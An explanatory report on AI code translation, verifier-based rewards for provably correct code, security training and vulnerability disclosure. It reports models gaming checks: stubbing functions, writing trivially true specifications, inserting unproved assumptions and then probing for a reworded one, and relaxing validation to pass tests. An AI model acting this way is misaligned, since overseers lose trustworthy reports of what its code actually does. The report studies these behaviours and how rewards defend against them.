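The six teams passed an average of 82.2% on TRACTOR's first set of 150 C programs, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%, according to *ORBIT* (2026), a paper about another translator. The second set has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines that make heavier use of pointers and manual memory management. Arvinte and Cornelius, whose team at Intel takes part in TRACTOR, published results for this set in August 2026. Their tool, IDEAS, forbids unsafe code except in the wrappers for C callers. The table shows how many projects passed all their tests.

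| Model | One attempt, no test results | Test results fed back during translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Neither model is among today's best. IDEAS uses the compiler and tests to reject and retry translations. It doesn't train the model, but the same checks could supply a reward.

A larger experiment shows what a model might learn if the compiler were the only check. Intel used IDEAS to translate about 112,000 lines of C for a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, and deliberately ran no tests. The result compiled with unsafe code forbidden, but the `git blame` command crashed immediately. The model had left several file operations as empty stubs and, in another place, had compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. Repairing the program with a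 coding agent took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 in model fees, compared with roughly $2,500 for the translation.

Many C projects have no tests that would work on a Rust version. For 68 libraries in TRACTOR's second set, Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests that compare the two versions. These tests exercised 88% of the branches in the C code on average and cost a median of $4.20 per library. As feedback during translation, they worked as well as tests written by experts.

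### How often translators accept wrong code

A behaviour check can also fail without anyone noticing. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 translators and re-tested the 11 whose developers had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. The re-test ran both versions on newly generated inputs and ignored differences where the C had undefined behaviour. It found defects in released translations from all 11 translators. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs.

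The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 cases, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would have shown the difference. One translation of the Unix program `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes. The true number of defects is probably higher, because when Hassnain planted errors to test the re-test, it caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the translator.

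### The Bun port

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, started with a much better behaviour check. Its developers had written it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and they kept having to fix memory errors. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun.

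The test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against both versions. It makes more than a million checks on each platform. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

At least two other instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. When the task was to make the code compile, Claude began replacing functions with stubs, as the model in Intel's experiment had done. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

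The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. The port used a kind of assertion that Rust removes from release builds, so the call was missing from the version users run, though the debugging version worked.

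Another regression shows the benefit of bounds checks. The Zig code had an off-by-one error in a list of file names, and the Rust port copied it. The port also set a limit too low, so large projects could now trigger the error. Rust stopped the program, whereas Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks and could have written past the end of the list.

By July, about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C and C++ libraries. The reviewers caught one error at the boundary with a C library. The new code set the library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with a pointer. The port therefore greatly reduces the amount of code where a memory error can start,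 but does not give Bun a full guarantee of memory safety.

### CodeMender's bounds checks

Developers can also get part of the memory-safety guarantee while keeping their code in C. Google DeepMind (2025) used its security agent CodeMender to add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library that SecurityBrief UK links to an earlier serious flaw. The annotations specify how much memory a pointer may reach, and the compiler uses them to add bounds checks.

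This protects the annotated code against buffer overflows, including undiscovered ones, but not against the use of freed memory. If an annotation gives too small a size, the program would stop on a valid image, so the project's tests still matter. CodeMender has since become a commercial product. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes it as an agent that finds, verifies and fixes vulnerabilities in a customer's code, using a language model together with prompts and tools from Google DeepMind.

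### A sorting function that returns nothing

Proof can cover far more than memory safety. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification along with the code, including preconditions that must be true when a function starts and postconditions that the function guarantees when it finishes. The verifier turns these into logical statements called proof obligations and tries to prove each one with an automatic solver. The programmer often has to add annotations to help the proof succeed, such as a loop invariant, which is a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop.

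Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line specifies that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order. Dafny accepts the function, and the proof is correct.

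The developer could try to strengthen the specification. The next table shows which programs would satisfy four versions of it, using the outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] as examples.

| Program | Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same values | In order, same values equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | [] | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
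| Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Sorts and drops duplicates | [1, 3] | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Sorts correctly | [1, 3, 3] | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Only the last version rules out all three wrong programs. In Dafny it takes one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. The specification still doesn't limit running time, so an attacker might be able to stall a slow sorting function with a long list.

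A model trained on the verifier's verdict could also cheat on the full specification. It could delete the new line, add a precondition that the input must be empty, or insert `assume multiset(b) == multiset(a);`, which makes Dafny accept the statement as true without proof. The empty list would pass in each case.

### Training a model with a proof checker

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that penalises these cheats. In their main task, the model gets a fixed specification and must write both the code and its proof. It has up to 20 turns per attempt, in which it can run the program, read the verifier's error messages and submit several versions. Each attempt is scored on its best submission, and for the largest model, GRPO compares eight attempts at each task.

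A pass-or-fail reward would give most early groups nothing but zeros, because writing a complete proof is hard. Ma and colleagues therefore give credit for each part of the proof:

score = P + 2 × complete − 1 × altered − 3 × assumed

P is the weighted share of proof obligations that the verifier could prove, with the most weight on postconditions. The other three terms are each 1 or 0. "Complete" means the whole program verifies and passes an audit, "altered" means the specification has changed, and "assumed" means the program assumes something it should have proved. An attempt that submits nothing scores −1.5.

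Applied to the sorting function with both postconditions, and assuming that these are its only obligations, the formula gives:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct sort with a complete proof | 3 |
| Correct sort, second postcondition unproved | 0.5 |
| Empty list | 0.5 |
| Empty list, second postcondition deleted | 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Empty list with the `assume` line | −2 |

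Neither cheat scores higher than an honest attempt. But the empty list scores the same as a correct sort with an unfinished proof, so GRPO does not favor the sort until some attempt completes the proof. Deleting part of the specification also scores higher than submitting nothing.

Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the attempt, so a model cannot raise P by adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant "true". In a second task, the model receives the code and writes only the proof annotations. For this task, the verifier also checks whether the annotations are strong enough to prove the facts in a hidden reference proof.

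After a model has been trained on this second task, its training stops and it helps with the first. It tries to complete the proof for each program the main model submits, and the better of the two versions counts.

The table gives results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 124 DafnyBench tasks held back from training. DafnyBench is a collection of textbook algorithms and small libraries.

| Training | Code and proof both accepted |
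|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward, with helper | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, without helper | 88.7% |
| Partial credit, with helper | 93.5% |

Partial credit made a large difference here, but on the annotation task it beat the pass-or-fail reward by only two tasks (76.7% to 75.2%). Training also raised the model's score on programs in Verus, a Rust verifier it had not trained on, from 17.2% to 36.6%. All these scores are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues tested many checkpoints on the held-back tasks and reported the best one.

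The paper reports an even larger gain, from 56.3% to 100%, on SWE-Proof, which is based on real changes to Python projects. It lists 109 tasks for this test, but no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3%. The figure fits 16 or 32 tasks, so the perfect score may rest on a small sample.

The audit was necessary. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed it, depending on the model's size, mostly because the model had rewritten a specification it was supposed to leave unchanged. By the end of training, the largest model almost never failed it. In one case, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption that made the verifier accept the program. After the audit penalised this, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

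The audit reliably checks the specification by comparing it with the original. It looks for smuggled assumptions by searching for constructs on a forbidden list, so it would miss any that the list leaves out.

### When the specification is wrong or missing

Ma and colleagues could hold the specification fixed because the benchmarks supplied one. Most software has no specification, and a model that writes its own can easily cheat. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model had to write Dafny specifications for existing code and earned a reward if the verifier found that the code met them. It learned to write specifications that were trivially true. For example, `ensures true` would earn the reward for a sorting function.

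*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes formal verification as a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". In that project, a model proposes new programming problems and learns to solve them in verified Rust. The description is fair for the solutions, since a program that fails its specification receives no reward. But verification doesn't show that the specification was worth meeting, and in the project's experiments, training worked well only when the problems were varied and suitably difficult.

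Developers can detect a weak specification more easily by testing it with programs they know are wrong. If the verifier accepts the empty list as a sorted version of [3, 1, 3], the specification is too weak. Such tests are easy to automate, but only one of the 34 translators in Hassnain's survey had its check tested on known-wrong code.

Even a proof tool can pass a wrong translation, as happened with VERT, one of the re-tested translators. VERT used Kani, a tool that can prove a statement for every input within set limits, to compare the C and Rust versions of a function. One function should compute n(2n − 1), but its Rust version computed n², which gives 9 instead of 15 when n is 3. VERT's records show that Kani passed it. In the released set-up, the program could never reach the line that compared the two results, so Kani never checked whether they matched. The same fault affected 20 other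 wrong translations.

For large programs, the proof may cover only a simplified model of the software. In SWE-Proof, the verifier checks a separate Python program that represents the behaviour a bug fix should produce. Ma and colleagues also had their model patch the real project, and they ran the project's own tests on the patch. Before this stage of training, the model completed the proof on 83 of 109 tasks but repaired the project on only 65, so on at least 18 tasks it had a valid proof but a patch that failed. Training raised the best repair rate from 59.6% to 72.5%. Work on the proofs may therefore help with patches, but the reward for this stage also included the results of each project's tests.

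### Flaws that remain outside

Programs written in memory-safe languages can still have many kinds of flaw. Java is memory-safe, but the Java programs in DARPA's contest still had flaws such as path traversal. A Rust program can also have the trust-boundary and authentication flaws that agents found hardest in CWE-bench.

Proofs can catch some of these bugs. Dafny normally requires a proof that every loop ends, which would expose endless loops like those in DARPA's contest. This requirement would not rule out the contest's slow search pattern, because the search eventually finishes.

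A verifier enforces only the access rules that someone has specified. Suppose a function must return the invoice whose number the user entered, and a proof shows that it always does. The function may still show one customer another customer's invoice. The developer can add a postcondition that the invoice must belong to the user, and the verifier will enforce it everywhere. But if the company's accountants need to see every invoice, that rule is wrong, and the verifier will still enforce it.

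## Whether training for defence also teaches attack

Attacks are easier to score than defences, which affects the security skills developers choose to train. In October 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published *MiMo-V2.6*, which describes how it trained two large models by reinforcement learning on coding, office work, visual design and security. For security, Xiaomi deliberately trained the models to reproduce known vulnerabilities, which it calls a foundational skill for offensive work. A developer who trains a model only to find and repair flaws may unintentionally improve its ability to attack, a side effect called offensive spillover.

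### Why Xiaomi rewarded attacks

In each task, the model receives a project's source code, a compiled copy of the program and a description of one known flaw. It has to produce a proof of vulnerability. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of places, so the verifier must confirm that the input triggers the right flaw. Xiaomi takes two facts from the sanitizer's report on the original crash, the type of error and the function where the crash appeared:

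reward = 1 if the error type and the location both match, otherwise 0

Suppose the report records a read past the end of an array in a function that parses headers. An input that causes the same kind of error in that function earns 1. A crash in another function or a different kind of error in the same function earns 0.

Xiaomi wanted a reward that was accurate, deterministic and quick to compute, and preferred this check to two others. Matching two pieces of text always gives the same answer and takes almost no computing time. The verifier in CyberGym, the benchmark for writing proofs of vulnerability, runs each proof on the vulnerable program and on the maintainers' repaired version, and accepts it if only the vulnerable one crashes. If the maintainers' fix is incomplete, a correct proof can crash both versions and score 0. Model judges, the other option, gave different verdicts on the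 same proof from one run to the next. Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz could also supply tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, more than Xiaomi could find for any other security task.

The check cannot tell apart two flaws of the same type in the same function. Programs also often crash somewhere other than where the code is wrong, as in every PatchBench task. A model can therefore earn this reward without working out what a maintainer should change.

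Xiaomi's rewards for ordinary coding took far more work. An agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared the patches with the test results. If a task had a reference patch, Xiaomi ran the tests eight times to find any that were unstable. Another agent searched the environments for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi kept closing loopholes until the agent found no more. During training, a model grader inspected the attempts and ranked the passing solutions on many tasks. Grading of all kinds cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

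The ranking seems to have been necessary. Without it, the models Xiaomi trained on code increasingly suppressed errors and relaxed validation to pass the tests. In a security patch, relaxed validation could itself be a vulnerability. A good reward for repair would need similar safeguards as well as a working attack to test the patch against.

Xiaomi chose vulnerability reproduction partly because other security skills build on it and partly because it suits large-scale training, which few defensive tasks do. According to a presentation at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, a developers' conference, security in general suits reinforcement learning because many steps of an attack have an observable success condition. A developer can therefore reward partial progress towards a full exploit, whereas a half-finished patch is hard to score.

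### What the training achieved

The next table compares the larger new model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with its predecessor. The last two rows are for skills outside security.

| Benchmark | What it tests | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | reproducing flaws | 40.0 | 94.0 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's own security tasks | 0.0 | 80.2 |
| SEC Bench Pro | reproducing complex flaws | 17.7 | 66.3 |
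| ExploitBench | stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | developing exploits | 0.2 | 17.8 |
| DeepSWE | long coding tasks | 19.0 | 71.9 |
| AutomationBench | office workflows | 16.0 | 53.1 |

Security tasks cannot account for all of the improvement in the first five rows. They made up only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks, or about 63 of the 1,568 in each training step, and the model improved just as sharply at coding. Xiaomi did not train a version without the security tasks for comparison.

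Xiaomi got a cleaner measurement from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Training it to imitate recordings of MiMo at work raised its score on a small version of MiMo Cyber Bench from 5.7 to 31.3, and GRPO on about 1,000 reproduction tasks then raised the score to 47.0. The test tasks resemble the training tasks, so the 15.7-point gain from GRPO shows that the model learned to reproduce flaws, but not that it learned to do anything further with them.

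Reproducing a flaw and exploiting it seem to be different skills. Epoch AI, a research group, separates finding a weakness from developing an exploit for it, and notes that an attacker needs both. Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly more than Pro, but 6.0 on ExploitGym, a third of Pro's score. Both models had the same kind of security training, so Pro's lead in exploitation probably comes from greater general ability.

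None of the five security benchmarks tests repair, so Xiaomi's results don't show whether a model that learns to trigger flaws also gets better at fixing them. If it does, developers could use the easy attack reward to train models for defence, but those models would also get better at attacking.

### Three routes from defence to attack

**Shared skills.** Defenders and attackers both have to read unfamiliar code, follow an input through it and find the mistake. Team Atlanta trained a small model to fetch definitions for a patch writer, rewarding it for well-formed requests and for patches that worked. Someone writing an attack on the same flaw would need many of the same definitions. There is some evidence that such skills carry over from one kind of software to another. Depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*, a security vendor's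 report on its own model, found that training on flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) also improved the detection of flaws in other software. That result covers only finding flaws, which both sides need to do.

**Attack inputs in the environment.** A verifier needs an attack to test a patch properly, though it can score an attack without a patch, as Xiaomi's does. Anyone who builds many repair environments therefore also collects many working attacks. How much the model learns from them depends on the design. If the verifier keeps the attack hidden, the model sees only a pass or a fail. If the model has to submit its own proof of the vulnerability with each patch, as in the semifinal of DARPA's contest, it practises attacking on every task.

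The environments are also easy to adapt for teaching attack. Switching a CyberForge task from repair to attack, for instance, mostly means changing the instructions and the score. Luo and colleagues tried to limit misuse of CVE-Factory's data by leaving out flaws that had no official patch, altering high-risk proofs to make them harder to misuse, and restricting the licence to research. A licence does little to stop a criminal, but a flaw with a public patch is less valuable to an attacker than an unknown one, at least on systems where the patch is installed.

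Long repair tasks improve a model's general coding ability and autonomy. They teach it to explore a large codebase, run commands, notice when something has failed and keep going. These skills help with almost any computer work, including attacks. Keeping attack inputs away from the model would not prevent it from learning them, and neither would removing every security task, because ordinary coding teaches the same skills.

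### What repair-trained models show

CVE-Factory's results are good evidence for the general route. Luo and colleagues tested their repair-trained models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks mostly unrelated to security. They compared these models with one trained on recordings of general command-line work.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | LiveCVEBench (repair) | Terminal-Bench (general) |
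|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| 4,000 general recordings | 21.7% | 27.5% |
| 3,000 repair recordings | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| 4,000 repair recordings | 35.8% | 28.8% |

The paper's abstract quotes 35.8% and 31.3% together, but these figures belong to two different models.

The model trained on 4,000 repair recordings solved 23 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, one more than the model trained on the same number of general recordings. Training on repairs therefore taught general command-line work about as well as training on that work directly. Of the 13 tasks the repair-trained model gained, four were in the security category, three involved debugging and two involved training models. The benchmark's categories don't separate attack from defence, so the four security tasks are weak evidence that training for defence also teaches attack.

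The training recordings came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so Qwen may have picked up general skills by copying it. With reinforcement learning on repair tasks, a model would have to learn those skills from its own attempts, and the transfer could be smaller.

Attack scores for models trained only on repair would be more direct evidence, but the large projects described earlier provide none. CVE-Factory and CyberForge report no attack scores. Feyospace-v1 improved on CyberGym, but that was the intended result of training on attack tasks.

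### Agents that patched better than they exploited

An older benchmark, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), seems to show that skill at defence can differ from skill at attack. It contains 40 flaws from 25 real systems, and companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. It turns each flaw into separate tasks for finding, exploiting and patching it, so attack and defence are tested on the same software.

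In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, any user could delete another organisation's project because the program never checked who owned it. In the exploit task, the agent has to show that the deletion works. In the patch task, it has to prevent the deletion without breaking anything else. One agent did this by adding a single condition to a database command.

The table shows how often agents succeeded within three attempts. Codex CLI and Claude Code are commercial coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The custom agent was a simple program that let a model run shell commands.

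| Model | Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Codex CLI | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | custom | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | custom | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The commercial agents patched far more flaws than they exploited, but a comparison of agents using the same model suggests that training was not the reason. With o3, Codex CLI produced 22 more successful patches than the custom agent but only four more successful exploits. Zhang and colleagues think the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing files helped more with writing patches than with exploits. The custom agent also had tighter limits on the number of steps and the length of its text.

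Refusals may have widened the gap. Codex CLI with o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% for the same model in the custom agent, whose prompt described the work as a security expert's hunt for bug bounties. A low exploit score can therefore partly reflect refusals that a different prompt may prevent.

The patch scores are probably too high as well. The verifier ran the project's checks and one exploit against each patch, and later studies found that similar checks accept many incorrect patches. BountyBench is good evidence that an agent's tools can favour defence, but no evidence that a model's training can. This matters because an attacker who obtains the model can connect it to different tools.

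### Anthropic's attempts to favour defence

Anthropic says it trained defensive skills in Claude Sonnet 4.5, let both offensive and defensive skills grow with general ability in Claude Mythos Preview, and tried to hold back cyber abilities in Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that a small team worked on Sonnet 4.5's ability to find flaws in code, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware. But defensive and offensive skills overlap. CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes Anthropic as listing "basic penetration testing" among the skills it expected to benefit defenders. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission, using many of the skills an intruder would use.

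Anthropic measured the result mostly with tests of finding and attacking:

- On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% within ten attempts. Sonnet 3.7, released about seven months earlier, had solved 35.9%.
- On CyberGym, it reproduced 28.9% of known flaws in one attempt with a spending limit of $2, a record at the time, and 66.7% in 30 attempts without that limit.
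- On repair, Claude judged that 15% of its own patches were equivalent to the human fix. Anthropic warned that this comparison rejects valid patches that take a different approach.

Anthropic gave no repair score for an earlier model, so these results can't show that the training improved repair. They do show that Sonnet 4.5, which was trained with an emphasis on defence, was much better at capture-the-flag challenges than the larger Opus 4.1. It did better in one attempt than Opus 4.1 did in ten. Spillover from defence to attack could explain this gain, but so could general progress, and Anthropic did not publish results for a version of Sonnet 4.5 trained without the security work. The tests also don't measure attack skill alone, since defenders can also use the ability to find and reproduce flaws.

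Six months later, Anthropic reported much stronger attack skills in a model that it said it had not explicitly trained for them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The measurements given with this explanation all measure attack. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. They also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 260 crashes in the two mildest grades and no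 complete takeovers. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in those grades and ten complete takeovers.

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A gap between defence and attack in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict a gap in the next. The gap may only mean that exploitation requires more general ability than repair, so models acquire it later.

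Outside tests support the claim about what Mythos Preview could do. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found it more capable than earlier models and watched it carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. Neither finding shows where the ability came from. An outsider would need to see the training data to check that explanation, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out coding or security tasks that taught the skills indirectly.

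Later in April 2026, Anthropic tried to separate progress in cyber capabilities from other progress. ITPro quotes the company as saying that, while training Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. The news site The Decoder reported that the model was much better at coding. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised the model card as showing better general abilities than Opus 4.6 and similar cyber abilities.

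If training a model to code normally improves its attack skills too, a model that gets better at coding but not at attack is a sign that the reduction worked. But the improvement in cyber abilities might have been small even without the reduction, and nobody outside Anthropic can compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without it. The word "experimented" also doesn't imply that the reduction worked. For defenders, the most important missing number is the effect on repair, because a method that makes a model worse at understanding vulnerabilities would probably make it worse at fixing them.

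Anthropic also added filters to Opus 4.7 that block suspicious requests, and it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a similar limit for a comparable model. Both measures control who can use a model's attack skills, even if training cannot separate attack from defence.

### An experiment that would measure spillover

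There seems to be no published study that trains copies of one model on repair alone and on attack alone, then tests every copy on both. Researchers could run one with existing materials. They would train four copies of the same model with the same amount of computing:

- **Ordinary coding:** the model fixes bugs that have nothing to do with security.
- **Repair with the attack hidden:** the model gets a bug report, and only the verifier has the proof of vulnerability.
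- **Repair with an attack required:** the model must submit a working proof along with its patch.
- **Attack alone:** the model submits only a proof.

The differences between the copies would correspond to the three routes. The following scores are invented to show the calculation.

| Training | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary coding | 38 | 40 |
| Repair, attack hidden | 41 | 52 |
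| Repair, attack required | 47 | 54 |
| Attack alone | 58 | 42 |

In this example, repair training that requires the model to write an attack raises the attack score by 17 points. Ordinary coding training alone raises it by eight, repairing security flaws adds three, and writing attack inputs adds six. A developer could hide the attacks instead of having the model write them, which would lower the attack score by six points and the repair score by two. Training on attack alone would be hard to justify as a way to produce defenders, because it improves repair by only two points more than ordinary coding does.

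Real results could reverse any of these conclusions. If hiding the attacks made models much worse at repair, developers would have to trade repair skill against limiting attack skill. If ordinary coding accounted for nearly all the spillover, redesigning the security tasks would do little to reduce it.

The three security copies should train on the same flaws. CyberForge's 1,034 planted flaws are suitable because each has a working proof and a project whose tests pass. The researchers should use reinforcement learning, since training on a stronger model's recordings would also teach the copies that model's other skills. They should score repairs with new attacks and comparisons of behaviour, as PatchBench does, so that false fixes don't count as defensive ability. They should measure reproduction and exploit development separately, in a closed environment, and record refusals separately from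 failures.

The test would need roughly 2,100 tasks, with one attempt each, to detect a difference of three percentage points between two copies that succeed about 40% of the time. Several attempts per task would reduce that number. The researchers should also repeat the training, because two runs of the same method can produce different models.

Xiaomi trained separate copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on coding, security, office work and visual design, but reported each copy's scores only in its own field. Testing the coding copy on the security benchmark would show how much of the security copy's 15.7-point gain training on ordinary coding can produce. Xiaomi has released the starting model and the training environments, so other researchers could train the copies again and test them on their own security tasks.

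The same experiment could test a selective reduction like the one Anthropic tried. The researchers would add a copy that gets both the repair training and the reduction, and compare it with the copy that gets only the repair training. The reduction would be useful to defenders if the attack score fell substantially while the repair score hardly changed. The researchers should then try to restore the attack skill with a little further training, since anyone who can download a model's weights could do the same.

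## Whether fixes arrive before attackers do

In training, a model's work on a patch ends when the verifier scores it, but a patch to deployed software protects users only after a maintainer accepts it and they install it. During 2026, AI models found flaws much faster than people could accept and install the fixes.

### From discovery to installation

A flaw in an open-source library usually goes through seven steps before the library's users are safe. The last column gives estimates of how much a better-trained repair model would speed up each step.

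| Step | What happens | Likely speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody finds a possible flaw | Small, since models already find more than people can check |
| Validation | Somebody reproduces it and judges its severity | Some, if the model supplies a working proof |
| Report | The finder tells the maintainers privately | Almost none |
| Patch | Somebody writes the repair | Large |
| Review | A maintainer decides whether to accept the repair | Depends on how often the patches are wrong |
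| Release | The project publishes a new version | Small |
| Installation | Users and companies update | Small, unless the update requires code changes |

A maintainer can quickly approve a sound patch with good tests, but false fixes create more review work. Installing a fix can also require coding, because a company may have to change its own program before it can upgrade a library. The agents in VulnBump did that kind of work.

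### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Cisco and Cloudflare, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not publicly available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla tested the model on Firefox, and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version.

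By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it because partners often fix flaws in their own software without announcing each one.

The public record covers only Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the model's findings and write reports on the real ones. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. The May figures for reports and patches come from an earlier version of the dashboard, quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026).

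| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, drew a much harsher conclusion. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The fixed flaws are about 0.6% of everything the models flagged. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that fixes rose by only 15 between September and November, while possible flaws rose by almost 12,000.

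Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but its dashboard shows 629 patches, a higher count than VulnCheck's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The dashboard also includes patches that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes, which can be about 45 days after the patch.

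The choice of count affects the trend most. The dashboard listed 421 patches in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws by November, not 15. VulnCheck's percentage is also a poor measure of maintainers' performance, since they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

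VulnCheck also warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic was still checking them. There is some evidence for this, as Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck cited the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as well, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so they aren't evidence that outsiders found the same flaws. In June, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace then, and asked how many of the flaws attackers would find first.

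### The shortage of reviewers

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its details become public, some maintainers issue fixes without announcing them, and the people who handle reports were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 of the early reports by late August. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, about 60% of them would have had no known patch in November. The true unpatched share may be smaller, because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

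Writing the patch does not seem to be the slowest step. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing a company's own code, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws reported to them, although Anthropic had found those with a stronger model. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives another example of an owner fixing its own systems quickly.

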